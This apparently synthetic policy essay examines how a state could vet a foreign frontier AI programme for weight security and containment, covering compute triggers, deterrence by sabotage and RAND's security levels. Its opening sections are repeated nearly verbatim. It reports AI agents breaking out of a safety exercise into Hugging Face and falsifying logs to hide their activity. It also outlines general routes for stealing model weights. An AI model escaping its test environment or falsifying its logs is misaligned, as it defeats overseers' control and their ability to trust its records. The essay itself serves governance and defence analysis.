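# Vetting another country's AI development for security and containment

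## What it means to vet another country's AI development

Vetting another country's AI development means assessing a foreign AI programme against set standards and using the result to decide whether to tolerate the programme or cooperate with it. The relevant programmes build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The standards cover security controls, which stop outsiders and insiders from stealing or tampering with the system, and containment, which keeps the system from acting or copying itself outside the environment its developer gave it. As of early December 2026, no state appears to have a general right to inspect a rival's AI laboratories. Any account of how such vetting would work therefore has to draw on proposals, the existing practices of nuclear inspectors and export-control officers, and what went wrong at AI companies during 2026.

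Suppose state A learns that a laboratory in state B will soon train a system able to break into well-defended computer networks on its own, or to guide a moderately skilled person through making a dangerous pathogen. A may have learned this from an intelligence service, an unusually large chip order or the laboratory's own press release. It could try to stop the training, do nothing, or tell B that it will accept the training if B first shows certain things. Most of the difficulty with the third option is deciding what B should have to show. A already believes the system is dangerous, but it doesn't know whether the danger will stay contained.

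### Theft, escape and stopping

A can ask whether somebody could steal B's system. A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever copies the weights has the model. With one copy, a criminal group or a third government gets the result of B's work without needing B's chips or researchers, and can then remove the restrictions B's developers built in. So A would want to know who can access the weights, how many copies exist, how much data could leave the network before anyone noticed, and how the laboratory screens its staff.

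A competitor can also take a model's abilities without copying its weights. In distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own system on the answers. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this to American models in "malicious campaigns", an accusation China called groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A laboratory can therefore guard its weights perfectly and still lose a good part of their value through the service it sells to the public.

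A can also ask whether the system could escape without anyone stealing it. Developers increasingly build agents, AI systems that carry out long chains of actions on computers instead of only answering questions, and they test an agent's hacking ability by letting it attack imitation networks. If an imitation network isn't fully isolated, the agent can end up attacking real systems. VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, relays a Reuters report of a similar case, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A needs to see which outside networks the test environment can reach, what passwords the agents hold, and who monitors them, including overnight.

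The remaining question is whether the developer would notice danger and stop. Halfway through training, a system may turn out to be more capable or less obedient than anyone planned. The vetting country needs to know whether the laboratory runs tests that would reveal this, whether it has decided beforehand which results would halt the work, and whether the person with the authority to halt it could do so in the week of a product launch. The answers depend more on the organisation than on its machines, and I suspect no document settles them, since nearly every laboratory can produce a policy. Better evidence would be a record of the laboratory having stopped once when doing so set it back.

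## What it means to vet another country's AI development

Vetting another country's AI development means assessing a foreign AI programme against set standards and deciding, based on the result, whether to tolerate it or cooperate with it. The relevant programmes build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The standards cover security controls, which stop outsiders and insiders from stealing or tampering with the system, and containment, which keeps the system from acting or copying itself outside the environment its developer gave it. As of early December 2026, no state appears to hold a general right to inspect a rival's AI laboratories, so any account of how such vetting would work has to draw on proposals, on what nuclear inspectors and export-control officers already do, and on what went wrong at AI companies during 2026.

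Suppose state A learns that a laboratory in state B will soon train a system that can break into well-defended computer networks on its own, or guide a moderately skilled person through making a dangerous pathogen. A may have learned this from an intelligence service, an unusually large chip order or the laboratory's own press release. A could try to stop the training, do nothing, or tell B that it will accept the training if B shows certain things first. Most of the difficulty with the third option is deciding what B should have to show. A already believes the system is dangerous, but it doesn't know whether the danger will stay contained.

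### Theft, escape and stopping

A can ask whether somebody could steal the system. A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that can be copied. A criminal group or third government that copied them would have the model without needing B's chips or researchers to develop it, and could then try to remove the restrictions B's developers built in. So A would want to see who can access the weights, how many copies exist, how much data could leave the network before anyone noticed, and how the laboratory screens its staff.

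Even if a laboratory guards its model's weights perfectly, a competitor can copy some of the model's abilities through the service the laboratory sells to the public. In distillation, the competitor sends the model a great many questions and trains its own system on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of this kind against American models, an accusation China called groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

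A can also ask whether the AI system could escape without anyone stealing it. Developers increasingly build agents, AI systems that carry out long chains of actions on computers instead of only answering questions, and test their hacking ability by letting them attack imitation networks. If an imitation network isn't fully isolated, an agent can end up attacking real systems. In one case reported by Reuters and relayed by VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A needs to see which outside networks the test environment can reach, what passwords the agents hold, and who monitors them, including overnight.

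Finally, the vetting country has to judge whether the developer would notice danger and stop. A system may turn out halfway through training to be more capable or less obedient than anyone planned. The vetting country needs to know whether the laboratory runs tests that would reveal this, whether it has decided beforehand which results would halt the work, and whether the person with the authority to halt it could do so even in the week of a product launch. These questions are more about the organisation than its machines, and documents probably won't settle them, since a laboratory can write a policy that nobody follows. A record of having once stopped work at a loss to itself would be better evidence.

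A developer that does well on one of these counts may still do badly on another. For example, a laboratory may protect its weights closely against theft but give its agents unrestricted access to the internet. But a developer that fails to notice danger will probably do badly on theft and escape as well, because it decides how much protection a system needs based on what it believes the system can do.

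Vetting for security and containment addresses the risks from accidents and third parties, not the possibility that B will deliberately use the system against A. If A mainly fears B's intentions, even a perfect result should not reassure it much, because a laboratory that nobody can rob, and whose systems do only what B wants, is if anything more useful to B as a weapon.

### Why keeping a limit is not enough

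Arms control usually involves checking whether a state is keeping to a limit, such as a maximum number of missiles or amount of enriched uranium. Proposals for AI often take the same approach by limiting compute, the processing power of AI chips, which can be measured by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Suppose countries A and B agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations, and B's laboratory uses 6 × 10^26. B has kept the agreement, but A still has good reason to worry because four hundred of the laboratory's employees can download the model's weights, and the AI agents in its test environment hold working passwords for outside services.

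The reverse can happen too. A programme may go over a limit and be very well protected.

Checking security and containment also differs from checking a limit. An inspector who checks a limit mainly has to catch a lie, because B knows how many operations it used. With security and containment, B may be honest but wrong. It doesn't want thieves in its network any more than A does, and it may sincerely declare that there are none. The developer's own records, which are the first thing it would show an inspector, may also be wrong, as in the Hugging Face case, where logs were falsified. On the other hand, A and B want some of the same things here, which they rarely do when they negotiate a limit.

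Findings on security also become outdated sooner. A missile count is accurate until someone builds another missile, but a finding that a laboratory is secure can become wrong as soon as attackers improve or an engineer changes a setting. Security is also a matter of degree. A laboratory may be secure against some attackers and not others, so A has to specify which attackers it has in mind.

A still needs some of the older kind of checking, which is verifying that what B declares is both true and complete. If B shows A an exemplary laboratory but runs a careless one somewhere else, A has vetted the wrong laboratory. Verifying completeness is an old problem in arms control.

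### What there is to look at

A frontier programme consists of chips, the data centre that houses and powers them, the weights, the code that trains and runs the model, the staff, and the environments where staff test the model. An outsider can observe some of these much more easily than others. Satellite pictures show a large data centre, its cooling plant and its power lines. Sales and customs records give a rough idea of the number of chips, but a poor one if B makes its own or smuggles them. Staff publish papers and post online when they change jobs.

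The weights are stored as a file, so satellite images can't show who has permission to copy them. The code and the test environments can't be seen from outside either. If B releases the model, A can query it and learn something about its abilities, but only after the training that A was worried about. A would still learn nothing about how B stores the weights.

By watching from a distance, A learns mostly how big B's programme is, which helps with limits. The parts that bear on theft, escape and stopping are inside the building, and A will learn about them only if B tells it or lets somebody in.

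Country A can judge how well country B protects its model weights by inspecting the security measures, without seeing the weights themselves. In principle, an inspector could confirm that the protection is adequate without learning anything about the model. But a good description of the security measures would also help someone trying to steal the weights.

### Ally, customer, rival

How much B will show depends on what B is to A.

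If B is an ally, the two governments may already share secrets, and they have officials cleared to handle them. A can ask detailed questions and get answers, but it lacks a believable threat. A government that needs B's bases and intelligence will find it awkward to declare B's leading laboratory unsafe. B may also wonder whether A's inspectors will pass what they learn to A's own companies, which compete with that laboratory.

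B may instead be a third country that buys A's chips. A can then threaten to withhold the chips and write its demands into the export licence, but it has less leverage once they are delivered. The risks also differ, because the customer may not be developing frontier AI. It may run a data centre where one of A's companies keeps a copy of its weights, which puts A's own secrets at risk, or it may rent computing power to a firm from a rival state. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the United States moved against such rentals on 16 November 2026, with a rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and tightens scrutiny of processor exports to several countries.

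If B is a rival, A has no goodwill to rely on and little to sell. B's security controls exist largely to keep A's spies out, so B will find a request from A to examine them absurd or provocative. B will certainly ask for the same access in return, so A should consider whether its own laboratories would pass.

Two states can stand in more than one of these relationships. The United States treats China as its main rival and also sells it chips, with Nvidia's H200 the most advanced that Chinese buyers can get under licence. Licence conditions give the United States leverage only over buyers who want the licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds up its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

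### Where the United States and China stand

US and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the US side had staffed it.

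The subject came up again at the Beijing summit of May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Of everything the governments have announced since, this comes closest to addressing theft, although exploiting a model can mean misusing a public service as well as stealing weights. The governments did not formalise a dialogue in May. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that talks planned for mid-September were to be the first official ones devoted only to AI in Trump's second term. On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying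 each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

Xi's visit to Washington a few days later turned this into an agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the White House fact sheet, which provides for a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue is next due to meet by November. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports the Chinese readout, in which Xi said more generally that the two sides can continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

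Nobody has said publicly which incidents would trigger the channel, or what one side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. The record of earlier direct lines between the two capitals is not encouraging. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the mechanism's advantage is that it doesn't require strategic trust, only an admission that both sides are vulnerable. That seems right, and it is why the channel is much easier to agree on than vetting.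 The channel is used when containment has already failed, and a government can report only what it has found out.

Bessent went a little further in a speech that the Treasury released on 10 November. He described the American aim as "to de-risk, not to decouple", as Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports. He said the two sides also "expect" to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Such an exchange could affect whether developers notice danger, but Bessent stated only an expectation, and it concerned only methods. State A could know exactly how B's laboratories test their models without knowing whether B had tested the model that worried A, or what the results were.

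Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Chinese state media reported that Xi called for "communication and coordination" against AI safety risks, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Even as Bessent described it, the agreement is a rule about how armies use AI, which is much closer to a classic arms-control limit than to vetting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that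 neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His plans are hard to guess, because at the summit he had declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". It is also unclear whether the dialogue agreed in September met in Shenzhen. Neither VOA nor The Straits Times mentions a session or any exchange of testing practices in its account of the summit.

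Nothing the two governments have made public lets either of them inspect a laboratory in the other country. They have published no security or containment standard that laboratories would have to meet, and no requirement to declare data centres or share test results. They also have not said what would happen if one side found the other's programme unsafe. The companies that hold the weights are not part of the notification scheme, a gap The Straits Times also notes. In the opening example, if A were the United States and B were China, A could hope for a call after an accident but would have no agreed way to ask for anything before the training began.

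Some observers doubt that much more is possible for now. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would settle for a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

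## When to demand vetting, and why a state would accept it

Before state A asks to vet a programme in state B, it needs a trigger, meaning some fact about that programme that turns a general worry into a specific demand. If A asks about every data centre, B will refuse and A will have lost goodwill over harmless projects, but if A waits for proof of danger, the dangerous system may already exist. Because B can still refuse a specific demand, A also needs leverage.

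### Four possible triggers

Many proposals start from training compute. A developer has to assemble thousands of expensive chips before a frontier training run can begin, so A has some chance of noticing before there is anything to steal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, has published an especially strict version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the prohibition would rule out training runs of a size developers have already carried out. A state that only wanted to choose whom to vet would presumably set a much higher threshold.

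A compute threshold misses systems that become dangerous without using more compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given level of ability by 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous system takes 10^26 operations to train today, in two years it would take about 10^25 at the slow rate and less than 3 × 10^22 at the fast one. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which doesn't count as training, or spread a training run over several sites that each look too small to matter. A can see when B orders a large number of chips, but B may only be expanding its commercial cloud services.

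Tested capability is closer than compute to what A fears, such as a system that can break into networks or help somebody make a pathogen. If A demanded vetting whenever a test showed such an ability, it would catch a small, efficient model that falls below a compute threshold and leave a large but harmless one alone. But Barnett points out that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, often miss important abilities, and that it is hard to translate a score into a level of risk. The larger problem is that nobody can test a model before training it, so the weights already exist when a test triggers vetting. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it afterwards, and ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many machines. Even if B deleted the model, it could not prove that it had deleted every copy. A also depends on B for the test results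 unless B releases the model.

A trigger based on the automation of AI research would apply when AI systems start designing their successors without much human help. Many researchers worry about this step because a small lead could then become a very large one, and because people would be supervising the systems least when they were changing fastest. The concern is shared in China. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* reports that TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, has written of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that includes recursive self-improvement. This trigger would miss a model that is dangerous for some other reason, such as skill in biology. It is also hard to tell when the trigger has been met, since developers already use AI coding agents heavily and may hand over the rest of the work gradually. Outsiders have almost no evidence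 to judge by, because a data centre running AI systems that do research looks much like one running AI customer-service agents.

A reported incident gives governments grounds to demand vetting without relying on a forecast. After the Hugging Face break-in, any government could ask OpenAI's home country what had gone wrong without first proving a theory about superintelligence. Chinese commentators have used the case in this way. CISS, the security studies centre at Tsinghua University, cites it as a reason for cooperation and adds that an open-source Chinese model helped to contain the agents. Outsiders can sometimes observe an incident directly, because the victim may be a foreign company. But this trigger works only after a failure has happened and somebody has noticed it, so it would miss a thief who copies weights undetected. It could also give laboratories a reason to report less, if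 honest reports lead to foreign inspections.

### Warning that may come too late

Barnett argues that governments may have no reliable indicator before the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, or how to tell whether a system could set off runaway AI research on its own. He therefore advises governments to act early, and most of his recommendations would keep their options open: tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, and requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents.

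He also sorts the ways of losing control by how hard they are to reverse. He counts a state's refusal of international verification as reversible, because the state can change its mind, but he considers the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. This gives A a reason to accept some false alarms, since a needless request for vetting does much less harm than a late one.

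A should probably tie different demands to different triggers. Once B passes a fairly low compute threshold, it could be required to answer questions about where its large data centres are and how it protects the model weights. A would demand entry only after evidence of automated research, an alarming test result or a serious incident. B is more likely to accept this than inspectors at every large data centre. The weakness is that a programme could pass the compute threshold and become dangerous without A ever learning that one of the triggers for entry had been met.

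### Chips, markets and shared benefits

Whatever triggers the demand, B has to prefer vetting to refusal. If B needs A's chips, A can offer them in exchange for vetting. A handful of factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and of the machines that print the circuits. Barnett calls this concentration an asset for governance and wants governments to preserve it. He also suggests that small buyers rent computing power remotely instead of owning chips, because chips in a few large data centres are easier to track. Renting would also increase A's leverage, because A can switch off a rented chip. None of this works well on a state that can smuggle chips or make its own, and each time A withholds chips, B has another reason to build factories.

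A can also close its market to B's models, or get its allies to do so, until B's laboratories meet a standard. Cai, a Chinese scholar whose argument Fudan University summarises, expects American pressure of this kind to backfire. He argues that Chinese developers are now trying to catch up with closed American models, and that more pressure would shift the competition towards a global open-source ecosystem. That would be a bad result for a state worried about theft, because anyone can download published weights.

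A can also offer B incentives to accept vetting. Scher and colleagues would attract reluctant states with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would keep economic sanctions for those that still refused. This might be enough for a country with no serious hope of leading in AI. But a country that hopes to lead will compare the offer with what it expects to gain by winning, and if it believes that powerful AI will transform its economy, no plausible aid package will match that gain. A can influence such a rival only by opening its own laboratories in return or by threatening B's.

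### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang developed the case for threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument and answer its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

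The argument begins with superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had it might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear arsenals. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Because rivals can't rely on assurances of peaceful use, they will see the project as a threat to their survival whichever outcome they expect.

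Rival states also have the means to interfere. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would slow a developer down when it most wants speed. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anybody recommends it. The threats range from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. A state that expects rivals to sabotage its bid for dominance has less reason to attempt it.

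According to Hendrycks and Khoja, states won't quickly accept verification without a strong reason, and the prospect of sabotage gives them one. State A can ask state B for transparency while increasing the pressure in stages. If B refuses and fortifies its data centres instead, A learns something about B's intentions and can more easily justify escalating.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that the threat may not deter. B loses its programme whether it gives it up or A sabotages it, so it might as well take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still push a determined rival towards safer methods and make it spend resources on defence. The objection is strong against a demand to halt, but much weaker against a demand for vetting, because a state that passes keeps its programme. Vetting therefore gives B a third choice that is less damaging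 than giving up the programme or having it sabotaged.

Vetting for security can also undermine MAIM, which depends on programmes staying open to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to fortify their programmes in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But if A vets B for protection against theft, it is asking B to fortify, and the better B's defences are, the less A can do to its programme covertly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. A could ask B for defences that stop criminals and disloyal employees but not a superpower's intelligence service. *Superintelligence Strategy* leans towards this approach, but B would have to agree to a security standard designed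 to leave it exposed to A.

### Seeing well enough to threaten

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side holds back because the other could still retaliate after being hit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formal comparison of the two. In the nuclear case, let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage to the attacker if it doesn't, and I the cost of making the attempt. The attacker gains on average only if winning is worth more than

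V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With D at 100 and I at 1, a strike with an even chance of success makes sense only if victory is worth more than 102. At a 5 per cent chance, victory would have to be worth more than 1,920. Arsenals that can survive a first strike keep π, the chance of success, low, so both sides wait.

In a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, the model has no equivalent of retaliation. A state that comes second is left with almost nothing if the leader succeeds, and shares in the ruin if the leader loses control of its AI, so waiting is dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such objections that MAIM never depended on retaliation, since rivals would disrupt a project before it was finished. That is a fair answer, but it requires A to know when B is getting close. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the same assumption, that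 rivals can detect some level of progress and interrupt it in time.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why this may fail. Intelligence services can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm or model design may matter as much, which is partly why DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may come in bursts too short to interpret, and the work is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen in the United States alone. The spying that would reassure A can also help it copy B's research, so B will resist it. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* contrasts this with arms control, noting that algorithms lack the detectable signatures of missiles.

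Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. A might see a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud service and attack a programme that threatened nobody, or it might miss a real breakthrough. Fear of missing a breakthrough makes a mistaken attack more likely. If each side suspects the other will strike on thin evidence, each has a reason to strike earlier.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They name fully autonomous AI research as an activity worth deterring, and cite projections that it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, rather than the days or weeks critics fear. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact thresholds. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the power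 grid.

The point about vague thresholds is persuasive, but it doesn't answer the objection. An attack on a power grid is obvious once it happens, while A might not notice automated research inside B's laboratory. It is also true that visibility is poor in every race, but that doesn't help A decide whether to act. The real solution offered is the transparency that states would accept under threat. Until that exists, A has to rely on spying to know when the threat is justified.

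But this gives B a better reason to accept vetting than fear of being caught. If A can't see B's programme well, A may attack B over something B isn't doing. If B's programme is innocent, B therefore gains from being able to show that.

### Vetting the vetter

A may find it embarrassing to grant B the same access in return. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most frontier laboratories as remarkably lax. The United States also could not easily argue that its laboratories fall outside the bargain because they are private companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, which found that they consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

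Mutual access between enemies has a precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept the equivalent for AI today, and suggests that both sides start by exchanging the locations of major data centres and updates on what their unreleased systems can do.

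Reciprocity also brings back the question of what A will do with a system that works perfectly, which vetting for security and containment doesn't cover. If B is behind, it may care more about this than about theft and escape. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if its AI made that easy. They see two main obstacles. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The people in charge may also change, or change their minds once they hold that much power.

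Many of the usual ways to prove good faith fail because of these obstacles. A public promise works because breaking it damages a government's reputation, but a government that dominated the world might not care. Spending money works even less well, because an aggressive state would gladly pay the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was ready, since it has more to gain from the delay.

Patell and Guest look for measures that would survive such a shift in power. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave. It could stop restricting knowledge of weapons programmes derived from AI to a few members of Congress. More speculatively, it could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host could seize or destroy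 the chips. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this now, and that a powerful enough United States might take the chips back.

A rival would need to confirm two things before it could believe any guarantee about American AI systems: that the systems it knows about lack the dangerous abilities or inclinations, and that no other systems exist. A faces the same two problems when it vets B. Even if a demonstration succeeded, its result might not last, because anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

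Even so, Patell and Guest are more hopeful than this list suggests. B would need complete reassurance only if it were sure that decisive dominance was possible, that the United States was about to get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy B. Real governments will be unsure of all three, so partial evidence may be enough to keep B from a desperate decision. By the same reasoning, vetting only has to make A confident enough about B's programme that living with it looks better than attacking it.

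### Those who would halt, and those who would lead

Vetting lets both programmes continue while reducing risks that neither government wants. A and B only have to agree that thieves shouldn't get the weights and that agents shouldn't break out of their test environments, even if they disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI think this is far too little. They argue that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably do what people want. If so, B's laboratory could meet every standard A set and still build a system that no containment would hold. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the advance towards superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades. The coalition would limit training, restrict research that makes AI generally more capable,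 and move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing models.

They concede that the agreement would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, impose costs on industry, risk leaks through inspection and create powers that authoritarian governments could abuse. They also say that the political will doesn't exist. But they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks, and that a halt by one country alone would achieve little. In 2025 they estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

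Whether MIRI is right about vetting depends mostly on how capable the system is. For today's models, which MIRI would leave in use, A can learn something worthwhile by checking who can copy the weights and what the test agents can reach. For a system much more intelligent than its overseers, a good result might be falsely reassuring. A could respond by refusing to tolerate programmes above some capability level, however well they performed. Vetting would then apply to systems below that level, and a halt to those above it. The two policies also begin in much the same way, because MIRI's plan starts with transparency and confidence-building measures.

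Those who want to preserve an American lead also object to vetting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which opposes this position, cites as examples a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of an effort like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and President Trump's insistence that the United States leads China and will continue to do so. The position rests on a serious concern that if China reached superintelligence first, its government might use it to make authoritarian rule permanent and extend it abroad. Reciprocal vetting also looks like a bad deal to the country that is ahead, since inspectors from the country behind have more to learn. And a country with a large lead can slow down to work on safety and still stay ahead.

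Rendall and colleagues answer that the United States might lose the race, that racing makes war more likely, and that competitors under pressure will neglect safety, so everyone could lose control of the result. They add that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right about China, an American race could lead China to race too. But neglected safety matters even to someone who wants the United States to win, because a lead is worth much less if another state can steal the weights.

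Chinese writers tend to favour cooperation on risk but to be wary of access. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua sees considerable room for the two countries to assess technological risks together outside the military domain. On military questions, Sun favours building on principles both sides already accept over rushing into technical cooperation, as the fuller text at CISS explains. Liu Chong proposes that the two countries adopt shared terms for risk without sharing model parameters or core technology.

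Liu's condition excludes less than it may seem to. A doesn't need to see model parameters (the weights). Core technology is harder to avoid, because an inspector checking whether a test environment is secure will learn something about how the laboratory works. Shared terms would still be useful before any inspection. If Washington and Beijing agreed on what counts as a serious incident, or at what point AI research has become automated, each would at least know what the other was likely to treat as grounds for demanding vetting.

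## Setting the standard for protection against theft

Once one of A's triggers has gone off and B has agreed in principle to show that its laboratory is secure, A has to say what counts as secure.

A worries less here about B, whose government it can talk to and threaten, than about a thief who has agreed to nothing and gets the same capability cheaply. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. Because nobody can recall a leaked model, B has to meet the standard before it has weights worth stealing.

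### Attackers and levels

Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote the RAND study after interviewing more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They first sorted hacking operations into five classes by the attackers' resources and skill, then defined a security level for each class as the protection that would probably stop operations in that class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures added |
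|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Commercial security products, a log of who accesses the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, strong encryption, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | A few central copies, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of defence |
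| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if the attacker has beaten all the others.

At SL3, the developer assumes that the attacker already has some advantage, such as a job at the laboratory or knowledge of an unpublished software flaw, so it reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. At SL4, it stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points and uses confidential computing, in which the chip shields the weights from the rest of the machine while the model runs. At SL5, it cuts the weights off from every outside network, except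 for copies that serve customers. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024 and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The study lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Attackers can run their own code on the laboratory's machines, steal passwords, break the system that controls access, or bypass it by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. They can use methods specific to AI, such as distillation. They can also tap cables or pick up the faint radio signals that computers give off, enter the building, tamper with a supplier's product, or bribe and threaten staff. Strength against one group doesn't make up for weakness against another. A laboratory with excellent network security can still lose its weights if an employee plugs in a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker control of the computer.

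RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A can therefore be fairly confident about which measures stop criminals, but much less so about which stop states.

The level that A should demand depends on which thieves it fears. SL3 would not reliably keep out a third government's intelligence service, while SL5 might also keep out A's own service and so prevent the covert sabotage that MAIM relies on. SL4 looks like a reasonable compromise, because it should defeat most routine state operations but not necessarily a top-priority one.

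Whatever security level A chooses, it should define that level by the attacker it must stop, and keep updating the measures needed to meet it. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources.

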